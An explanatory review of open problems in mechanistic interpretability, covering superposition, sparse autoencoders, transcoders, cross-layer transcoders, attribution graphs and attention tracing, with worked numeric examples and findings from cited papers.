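# Open problems in mechanistic interpretability: how features combine, when they are causally sufficient, and how to evaluate sparse autoencoders on large models

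## What are features and sparse autoencoders, and which questions about them are open?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by examining the computation inside it. Researchers look for meaningful internal parts, usually called features, and for how those parts produce the output. The networks discussed here are language models, which predict what comes next in a text. The main tool for finding features in them has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the language model's internal numbers as a short list of active items from a large dictionary. Researchers have not yet settled how features combine into computations, when a set of features is enough to produce a behaviour, or how to tell whether an SAE works well.

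### Inside a language model

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector a layer computes for a token is called an activation. In Pythia-70M, a small open model used in early work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), each activation has 512 numbers.

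Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives, and the running total is called the residual stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) express this as an equation in which the stream at any layer equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. If we ignore some rescaling steps, the contributions of different components are therefore separate terms in a sum, which is a large part of why breaking the model into parts looks feasible.

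Each layer has two kinds of component. One of them, attention, moves information between tokens. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, divide this process into choosing which token to read from and choosing what to copy from it. In their example, a text mentions Aunt Sally, and the word "Aunt" appears again later. One part of the attention mechanism matches the new "Aunt" to the earlier one, so that the model attends to "Sally", the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". Another part copies "Sally" to the current position.

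The other component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. The classic nonlinear function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

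### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons are an imperfect unit of study because, although some respond to one recognisable thing, many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. There is even less reason to interpret single coordinates of the residual stream. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that applying a random linear transformation to such a space and undoing it in the weights that follow would give an identical model with entirely different coordinates. MLP neurons are better candidates because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which gives their axes a special status but does not guarantee that features line up with them.

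Elhage and colleagues therefore treat a feature as a direction in activation space. If several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A neuron would then look polysemantic because many feature directions have a component along its axis.

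Three features in two dimensions are enough to see how this can work. Put the directions 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1 points along (1, 0)
- feature 2 points along (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3 points along (−0.5, −0.87)

We read a feature's strength from an activation by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5, which is the interference between them. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, giving 1, 0, 0, so the two dimensions represent all three feature strengths without error in this case.

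Now let features 1 and 2 both be active at strength 1. The activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU still silences feature 3, but each active feature has lost half its strength to the other. With unequal strengths it gets worse. If feature 1 is at 1 and feature 2 at 0.4, the reading for feature 2 is −0.1, and the ReLU deletes a feature that was really there. With all three at strength 1 the directions cancel, and the activation is the same as for an empty input. (In larger arrangements two active features may happen to lie at right angles, and then they leave each other alone.)

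So the scheme is useful only if features are rarely active together. If each of the three is independently active on 5% of tokens, two or more are active on about 5% of the tokens where any is active. If each is active half the time, that share rises to 57%.

Elhage and colleagues tested this by training small networks to compress synthetic features into fewer dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When five features of varying importance were always active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When five equally important features were each active 5% of the time, their learned directions formed a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU to remove interference, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

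These results show that superposition occurs in small networks on data built to suit it. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what carries over to real models, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. The survey cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough for each feature to have its own. By late 2026, several groups were arguing for a return to neurons as the unit of study.

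### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE faces the toy problem in reverse. It has only the activations, and training has to recover the directions and their strengths. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, gave the design that later work modifies. It has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation h,

z = ReLU(E h + b)

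ĥ = D z + d

Here E and D are matrices, b and d are lists of constants, and training sets all four. Each entry of z is a latent, and z has more entries than h, often many times more. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one latent, and together the columns form the dictionary. The output ĥ is the SAE's attempt to rebuild h. Training lowers the loss

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + …)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is an L1 penalty on the total strength of the active latents, weighted by λ. It replaces a penalty on the number of active latents, which changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient for training. The directions must also have a fixed length. Otherwise training could make the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions to compensate, with no gain in sparsity.

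The three directions from the triangle can serve as a dictionary. Suppose the encoder and decoder both use them (Cunningham and colleagues also tied the two together), every entry of b is −0.1, d is omitted, and λ is 0.2. The activation h = (0.9, 0.1) has dot products of 0.9, −0.36 and −0.54 with the three directions. Adding −0.1 and applying the ReLU gives latents of 0.8, 0 and 0, so the decoder returns (0.8, 0). The squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the loss is 0.18.

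Setting latent 1 to 0.96 and latent 2 to 0.12 would reconstruct h exactly, but the penalty alone would then be 0.21. Training therefore produces the sparser, slightly wrong reconstruction. It also sets latent 1 to 0.8 rather than 0.9, the activation's actual extent in that direction, because the loss at 0.9 would be higher, at 0.19. Researchers call this second effect shrinkage. The objective causes both kinds of error, so an SAE always leaves a remainder, and its size in large models has to be measured.

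A latent is learned in training and may not match a feature that the language model uses. To find out what a latent responds to, Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure now known as autointerp. A language model reads passages on which the latent fires, describes what they have in common, and uses that description to predict how strongly the latent fires on other passages. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The first five latents from one early layer of Pythia-70M scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The two highest-scoring latents were described as responding to the number 5 (with some names mixed in) and to words beginning with "w". On average, latents scored higher than the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, but this advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the final layer.

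Later designs mostly change how the SAE decides which latents may be active:

- ReLU SAEs are the design above, with an L1 penalty and the shrinkage that comes with it.
- TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents on each token.
- BatchTopK SAEs apply that budget to a whole batch of tokens, so that one token may use many latents and another few.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, below which it is zero and above which it keeps its full value, and they penalise the number of active latents by means of an approximate gradient.
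- Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries inside one SAE, so that the first few latents must rebuild the activation by themselves, then a larger group, and so on up to the full set.

The nesting is meant to reduce feature absorption, a fault that training for sparsity encourages. In feature absorption, a specific latent, such as one for commas, also represents what a general "punctuation" latent should, so the general latent fails to fire on commas. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a standard SAE showed this fault, and the nested version avoided it, in a synthetic test where specific features always appeared together with their general ones. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting does not make the same useful latents reappear from one training run to the next.

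The usual measures also disagree on which variant is best. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, compared three variants on Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, with an average of about 16, 32 or 64 active latents per token (the L0). BatchTopK rebuilt the activations more accurately than JumpReLU at all three levels. But when they fed the rebuilt activations back into the language model, BatchTopK harmed its predictions less than JumpReLU did only at an L0 of 16.

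### Intervening on a model

Describing when a latent fires shows only what it correlates with. To learn whether the model uses the latent, researchers change the model's activations and observe the effect on its output. Three interventions are common in this literature. For a single latent, each adds a multiple of the latent's direction D_i to the activation.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. To ablate latent i, researchers replace h with h − z_i D_i. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent that fires on apostrophes, the prediction that fell most was the letter "s", as one would expect if the model uses the latent to complete words like "let's". To ablate a whole neuron or layer, researchers replace its activation with zero or with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly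 more principled because zero is not a special activation value.

Activation patching copies a value from one run of the model into another. For a latent, the change to h is (z_i′ − z_i) D_i, where z_i′ is the latent's value on the other input. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" and measuring how the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" change locates the parts that handle the landmark. Copying from an Italian version of the same sentence locates the parts that register the language. The choice of the second prompt therefore determines what a patching experiment can find, whereas an ablation would disturb both kinds of information together.

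The direction of copying also matters. If copying values from the normal run into a run on an altered prompt brings back the right answer, those values were sufficient to restore it. If copying values from the altered run into the normal run breaks the answer, the values they replaced were necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

Steering adds a direction v to a model's activation h at a chosen strength α, giving h + αv, usually while the model is generating text. The direction may come from an SAE's dictionary or from something much simpler, such as the average activation on prompts that a model refuses minus the average on prompts that it answers. Barez and colleagues regard successful steering as evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, but not as an explanation of how the model produces it.

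### Three open questions

In January 2025 some thirty researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and a number of universities and smaller groups set out what their field could not yet do. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe reverse engineering as three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the description. They found trouble at every step, and much of it concerned SAEs and their relatives. Their list of complaints is long:

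- reconstruction errors are too high, and dictionaries for large models are expensive to train
- the method assumes that features are directions which simply add up, and some representations do not fit that assumption
- sparsity is a poor stand-in for interpretability once training pushes on it hard
- the dictionary treats features as a loose bag and leaves their arrangement relative to one another unexplained
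- it is not obvious how to apply the method to features spread over several attention heads or layers
- an SAE decomposes the activations that go into and come out of a mechanism, but not the mechanism itself
- the concept that a user needs is often missing from the dictionary

Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature, and this gap in theory underlies these problems. Elhage and colleagues tried three working definitions without committing to any.

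Several of the complaints stem from the open question of how features combine. A list of active latents shows what a computation uses but not its steps. Those steps are in the weights, which superposition also makes harder to interpret. In the triangle, the effective weight from feature 1 to the readout of feature 2 is −0.5 purely because the features are packed together, although the two are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider such weights a central obstacle to moving from explaining one prompt to explaining the model in general. Sharkey and colleagues add that researchers have studied how models store features in superposition much more than how models compute with features in superposition. Elhage and colleagues did train a small network to compute absolute values in superposition, which shows that such computation is possible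 in a simple case.

A set of features is causally sufficient for a behaviour if the model still produces the behaviour when everything else is ablated. Barez and colleagues list this test with two others: whether removing a feature removes its effect, and whether the feature affects anything besides its supposed concept. Sufficiency is hard to test because an SAE fails to reconstruct part of the model's activations. Some researchers add this part back as an "error" component, so that the features and the error together equal the original activations. Sharkey and colleagues object that this component contains everything the SAE missed, so an explanation that relies on it is incomplete by an unknown amount.

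SAEs are hard to evaluate because nobody has the true list of a real language model's features to compare against. Researchers instead use substitutes such as reconstruction error, sparsity and autointerp scores, but two reasonable measures ranked the same SAEs differently in the Gemma comparison above. Sharkey and colleagues also criticize the field for too often treating hypotheses as conclusions, and say that faithful explanations are hard to distinguish from merely plausible ones.

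These questions depend on one another. A causal test ablates or patches units from a dictionary, so flaws in the dictionary affect the test. A circuit, meaning a set of parts and the connections through which they produce a behaviour, needs units that combine in a way researchers can follow. Results about causality or circuits are hard to trust if nobody can tell whether the units are good. Yet one of the better ways to judge a dictionary is to check whether its latents pass causal tests and form circuits that predict something. Suppose a researcher keeps twenty latents, ablates the rest, and the behaviour disappears. The experiment alone cannot show whether the proposed circuit is wrong, the dictionary left an essential piece in the remainder, or the dictionary split one feature across several latents and the researcher kept only some of them.

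## How do researchers trace features through a computation?

Suppose an SAE at one layer finds latents for "Dallas" and "capital" active on a prompt, and an SAE at a later layer finds one for "Texas". These lists do not show whether "Dallas" activated "Texas", or whether "Texas" contributed to the model's answer. To explain the computation, researchers have to measure how much each latent contributes to later ones, and many of those contributions pass through MLP blocks.

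Inside an MLP block, the same latent can have different effects on different inputs. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(p + q − 1), where p and q are the activations of two latents. Raising p from 0 to 1 leaves the neuron's output at 0 when q is 0, but raises it from 0 to 1 when q is 1. The connection from p to the neuron therefore has no fixed strength, and a single SAE latent usually involves a great many neurons.

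Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that helps activate a later latent. Patching can confirm this on one input, but it doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether the Polish-surname latent activates on some inputs where the later one does not.

### Transcoders

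Dunefsky and colleagues get around the problem by replacing the MLP block with a simpler substitute. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict the block's output from the block's input. Training lowers the squared error of that prediction, plus the same L1 penalty as before. Each latent has an encoder vector (a row of E), which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector (a column of D), which it adds to the residual stream when it fires. Between the output of one transcoder and the input of a later one, the stream only adds things up, if we set attention and rescaling aside for the moment. The direct contribution of latent i to a later latent j is therefore

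z_i × (D_i · E_j)

The first factor depends on the prompt, while the second comes from the weights alone and so is the same for every input. SAEs could not provide such an input-independent factor.

The same method works on the vocabulary. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues took the dot product of its encoder vector with the embedding of every token. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". From these they could guess that the latent responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones, without looking at any text that activates it.

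Using transcoders instead of SAEs does not seem to make latents harder to understand. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random transcoder latents and 50 random SAE latents from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents, a difference too small to favour either.

### Cross-layer transcoders and the replacement model

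*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025) turned this idea into a method for tracing whole computations and applied it to an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The method uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. For instance, the CLT predicts the third MLP block's output by summing what the active latents of layers 1, 2 and 3 write there. All the CLT's layers are trained together to minimize their combined reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty.

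Researchers use cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) because transformers often amplify the same information at several layers. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a piece of information fades relative to the rest unless later layers keep amplifying it. If every layer has its own transcoder, each round of amplification appears as another latent. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, which the CLT collapsed into latents at layer 1. In a pair of graphs for a capital-city analogy, the average path from prompt to output was 3.7 steps long with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT.

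The merging can also hide real steps. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer version showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the two groups reinforced each other. The CLT version shows none of this. If the model does work that way, the CLT version oversimplifies it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows in a toy model that a CLT can rewrite a multi-step circuit as several single-step ones.

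A CLT also takes a lot of compute, because the number of decoder vectors grows with the square of the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor for a CLT with 2 million latents on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and about 3,800 hours for one with 5 million latents on the 9-billion-parameter version. Their own largest CLTs had 10 million latents for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku. The 18-layer model's CLT used an average of 88 latents per token and had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Haiku's used 235 and still had an error of 21.7%.

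A replacement model substitutes the CLT's predictions for the output of every MLP block and computes attention as usual. Ameisen and colleagues tested one on passages whose next token the original 18-layer model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes trivial cases. The two models' most likely tokens matched on 50% of these passages. This is a good result given that every MLP block is replaced and errors grow from layer to layer. But on the other half of the passages, a graph of the replacement model's computation would show how it reached a different answer from the original's.

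### The local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the output of every MLP block at every token, and add a constant to each CLT prediction to make it equal the recorded output. They also freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. This produces the local replacement model, whose activations and outputs match the original's exactly.

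The match is exact by construction. It would be just as good if the CLT predicted nothing, because the added constants would supply everything. The match also fails when the prompt changes, because the error terms are specific to one input (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). The corrected model is still useful because, with attention and rescaling frozen, each latent's activation threshold is the only nonlinear step left. Everything between one latent and the next is linear, so researchers can divide a latent's input exactly among its sources.

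An attribution graph records this division for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the likely output tokens. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nobody knows what produced the error. The weight of an edge is the source's activation multiplied by the virtual weight, which is the effective weight from source to target, combining everything the source writes and the target reads.

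### One edge in numbers

Take a residual stream with only two dimensions. Latent s reads at layer 1 and has an activation of 2. Its decoder vector for layer 1 is (0.5, 0.1) and its decoder vector for layer 2 is (0.3, 0.2). Latent t reads at layer 3, on the same token, and its encoder vector is (1, −0.5). By the time t reads the stream, s has written to it twice, so the virtual weight is

(0.8, 0.3) · (1, −0.5) = 0.65

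and the edge from s to t has a weight of 2 × 0.65 = 1.3.

If t were on a later token, the contribution would have to pass through attention. Suppose an attention head in layer 3 gives the earlier token a weight of 0.4 and copies its vector unchanged. The edge would then be 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52. The frozen model holds that 0.4 fixed, so the graph does not explain why the head attended to that token.

In this example, t has three other inputs on the same token: another latent contributes −0.4, the token's embedding 0.3 and an error node 0.2. These bring t's total input to 1.4, and t fires at that strength if its threshold is lower. In absolute values, the error node contributes 0.2 out of 2.2, or 9% of t's input.

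Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph is such unexplained input. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes (91% for t), weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens, rather than at error nodes, and reaches the output through latents. The replacement score is much stricter because losses accumulate at each step. If every node along the way had a 91% share, about 62% of the influence would be left after five steps. For one prompt, the CLT's graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, the completeness score was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37.

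### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues replace every edge weight with its absolute value and scale the inputs of each node so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix A. Multiplying A by itself gives the influence along two-step paths, multiplying again gives three-step paths, and the total over paths of every length is

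B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. B gives each node's total influence on the output. They keep the nodes that together account for about 80% of it, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

The thresholds are a matter of choice, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, and they make a considerable difference. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87. The default of 80% left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and at 70% there were 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. (Nodes removed by pruning count as errors here.)

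The remaining latents are often near-duplicates. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", three different latents fire on "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter matters for the acronym, and all three have positive edges to the same later latents. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group them by hand into one supernode. They found no automatic clustering method that covered all the groupings they needed.

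Supernodes compensate for a mismatch between the dictionary and the concepts researchers care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, as a real "say 'during'" latent would be. They found none, and the latents became more specialised as the CLT grew. Grouping latents into supernodes fixes the mismatch, but it takes a lot of work and some subjective judgement.

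### Checking the graph against the real model

The analysis so far describes the local replacement model, which could produce the right activations through a different mechanism from the original model's. To test whether the original model uses the same mechanism, Ameisen and colleagues change a supernode's activation, inject the change into the original model's MLP outputs, and measure the effects on later latents and the output. In the acronym example, they reversed the sign of the "Digital" supernode's activation and, in a separate test, that of the "Analytics" supernode. Each change weakened the later "say DA_" supernode, as expected from the graph.

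These checks are weaker than they may sound. Ameisen and colleagues hold MLP outputs fixed over a range of layers, let the model compute them normally only after that range, and keep attention frozen throughout. They explain that under these conditions, a direct effect of one latent on another is almost certain to agree with the graph. The informative test is of indirect effects, such as whether suppressing latent A also reduces latent C when A excites B and B excites C. They also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often had to push latents to negative values before the output changed.

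In a broader test over 20 prompts, they ablated every latent in the graph and compared the effect on later latents with the influence that the graph predicts. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graphs mostly identify the right connections. They also applied the same disturbance to the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The agreement fell substantially over further layers, so short paths through a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

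### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Haiku. Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do the same, or it might have seen enough similar sentences in training to go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin".

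The graph contained latents for Dallas, which activated latents for Texas. Latents for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes naming a capital city. This group and the Texas group both helped activate latents that promote saying "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model takes the two steps internally, and that a shortcut also exists.

They then inhibited one group at a time in the original model:

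- Inhibiting the Dallas latents reduced the Texas latents and the "say Austin" latents, but hardly touched the "say a capital" group. The model now named other state capitals.
- Inhibiting the "capital" latents had the opposite pattern. The "say a capital" and "say Austin" groups weakened while Texas remained largely unchanged.
- Inhibiting the "say a capital" group made the model continue with something that was not a capital.

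If the answer depends on an intermediate "Texas", replacing Texas with another state should change the capital. Lindsey and colleagues traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of California latents in the corresponding position. When they suppressed the Texas latents on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps also worked with places that are not US states, although some needed a stronger intervention.

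The swap is better evidence than the inhibitions, because damaging part of a network can make it fail for many reasons, whereas "Sacramento" is a specific answer that nothing in the prompt suggests. The swap confirms that the state is a separate, replaceable step in producing the answer. It does not show that the graph includes everything that matters, or how much the shortcut contributed to the original answer.

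The Dallas example is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate, though they say this is hard to quantify, that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they report only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Some failures are easy to diagnose. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malware written in scrambled letters, which Haiku refuses, almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the graph showed the latents involved in the refusal but not where they came from.

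### Replications and later improvements

In May 2025 Anthropic released an open-source library for making these graphs, developed by two of its research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski. The non-profit lab EleutherAI wrote another, and the company Goodfire built its own version to study how GPT-2 handles "greater than" comparisons. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and collaborators from five organisations reviewed these efforts later in 2025. The replications reproduced many of the original findings in small open models, but some parts were uninterpretable and others were missing. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better than per-layer ones, though not dramatically. In many cases there were too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

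In one experiment, researchers trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the replacement model's output closer to the original's. The KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of predictions, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705, which means the graphs explained slightly less even though the replacement model imitated the original better.

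CLTs now take less compute to train. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with about a million latents on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours, on one machine with eight H100 processors. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for their CLTs. When they trained directly for the replacement score, the results were unstable and noisy.

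The most recent improvement concerns how a CLT distributes its active latents over the layers. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, observed that the middle layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, are much harder to reconstruct than the first few or the very last. Giving every layer ten latents per token is therefore wasteful. Their method ranks all latents from all layers together and keeps the 360 strongest. After training, layer 16 received an average of 14.4 latents per token and the last layer 0.9. They compared it with three other ways of training a CLT of the same size:

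| How the CLT chooses active latents | Active latents per token | Variance left unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK, same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| BatchTopK, shared across layers and tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The gains are small, and even in the best version, 38% of the influence on the output starts from error nodes. JumpReLU has the second-best replacement score despite having the worst reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its high score to its larger number of active latents, which provide more routes through the graph. Replacement scores are therefore comparable only between CLTs that are about equally sparse.

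Researchers have also extended the method beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a version of Gemma 3 that accepts images, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to models that generate images by removing noise in steps. A DifFRACT graph explains one latent at one position and one step, not the whole image.

### From one prompt to all prompts

An attribution graph records a single run. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's review calls such graphs "execution traces", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. A general account would need connections that hold for every prompt, and virtual weights seem the obvious candidate. The weight of 0.65 between s and t in the example above does not depend on the prompt, at least for the direct path on the same token. In principle, researchers could compute this weight for every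 pair of latents and use the results to identify the model's circuits.

Interference prevents this. Millions of latents share a residual stream with only thousands of dimensions, so almost every pair has some virtual weight, as the unrelated features in the triangle did. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a latent that promotes saying the name of a game, and many of the connected latents had no discernible relation to games. They also sampled 1,000 latents and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among the most extreme positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined latents that were never active together, so those weights have no effect in practice. According to Olah and colleagues, the team studied single prompts mainly to avoid interference weights.

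One remedy is to take into account how often two latents are active together. Ameisen and colleagues define the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) from latent i to latent j as

TWERA_ij = V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

where V_ij is the virtual weight, a_i and a_j are the two activations, and E is the average over a large body of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, counting most heavily the tokens on which the target is strongly active. If it is 2 for our latents s and t, their TWERA is 0.65 × 2 = 1.3. An unrelated latent with a virtual weight of 3 that never fires together with t gets 0. For the game latent, ranking by TWERA removed many of the unrelated connections and kept the sensible ones, such as a link to a latent for ultimate frisbee.

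TWERA can overrate connections with small virtual weights. In the same example, a latent with a virtual weight of only 0.1 gets a TWERA of 1.5, higher than that of s, if its weighted average activation is 15. Ameisen and colleagues did find tiny virtual weights with high TWERA values, which came mostly from co-occurrence statistics. A worse defect is that TWERA can miss strong inhibition. If a latent with a virtual weight of −5 silences t whenever it fires, the two are never active together, so its TWERA is 0, the same as for a meaningless connection, although it may be one of the most important influences on t. The measure also omits everything that travels through attention. Still, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that TWERA-ranked connections modestly helped a language model guess which latents would change an output.

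Another remedy is to restrict the analysis to a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the latents active on at least ten of them. Most virtual weights among these latents in Haiku made sense. Some latents detect one of the numbers being added. They feed "lookup table" latents, which respond to combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. These feed latents for sums ending in 5. Other latents compute the approximate size of the sum in parallel.

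The lookup step has a mathematical explanation. A latent's input, before its threshold, is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. If the latent fires on the first two sums, it must also fire on at least one of the other two. No single latent can therefore compute directly from the two numbers whether their sum is 5. Interventions supported this account, though not perfectly. On 36 + 59, suppressing the latents for the final 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91.

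The same filtering is harder to apply to tasks less tidy than arithmetic, where nobody can list every relevant prompt. A 2026 study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, examined interference weights inside a trained transformer. For a subset of virtual weights, the researchers measured each weight's "helpfulness" by ablating it alone and checking whether the model's predictions got worse or better. They found both helpful and harmful weights across the full range of sizes. A researcher who reads only the largest weights will therefore miss parts of important circuits and include connections that make the model's predictions worse.

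## Which ways of combining features do current methods miss?

Even on a single prompt, an attribution graph does not show why the model attended to one token and not another, because the method freezes attention. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph has a strong edge from latents on the first "Sally" to the output, but nothing that explains why the model attended to that token.

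### Why an attention head attends where it does

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this step. An attention head gives a score to each pair of tokens. The token that receives information supplies a query, the token it might read from supplies a key, and both are linear functions of the residual stream. The score is therefore

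score = x_q · (W x_k)

where x_q and x_k are the activations at the two tokens and W combines the head's query and key weights. An SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of latent directions, plus a constant and a reconstruction error. Multiplying out the two sums turns the score into a list of products, most of them of the form

a_i × b_j × (D_i · W D_j)

Here a_i is the strength of latent i on the query token, and b_j is the strength of latent j on the key token. The last factor depends only on the weights. The head then converts its scores into shares of attention with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum.

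Suppose a multiple-choice question has two options. A "need an answer" latent is active at strength 1 on the query token, a "correct answer" latent is active at strength 2 on the right option and 0 on the wrong one, and the weight factor for this pair of latents is 1. The scores are then 2 and 0, so the right option gets 88% of the attention. Kamath and colleagues found heads in Haiku that work roughly like this on a question about the year World War II ended. They tested this explanation by suppressing the "correct answer" latents on the right option and adding them to a wrong one.

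On the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads combined a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents from the key on "Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to do this in roughly 3–10% of all heads, because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

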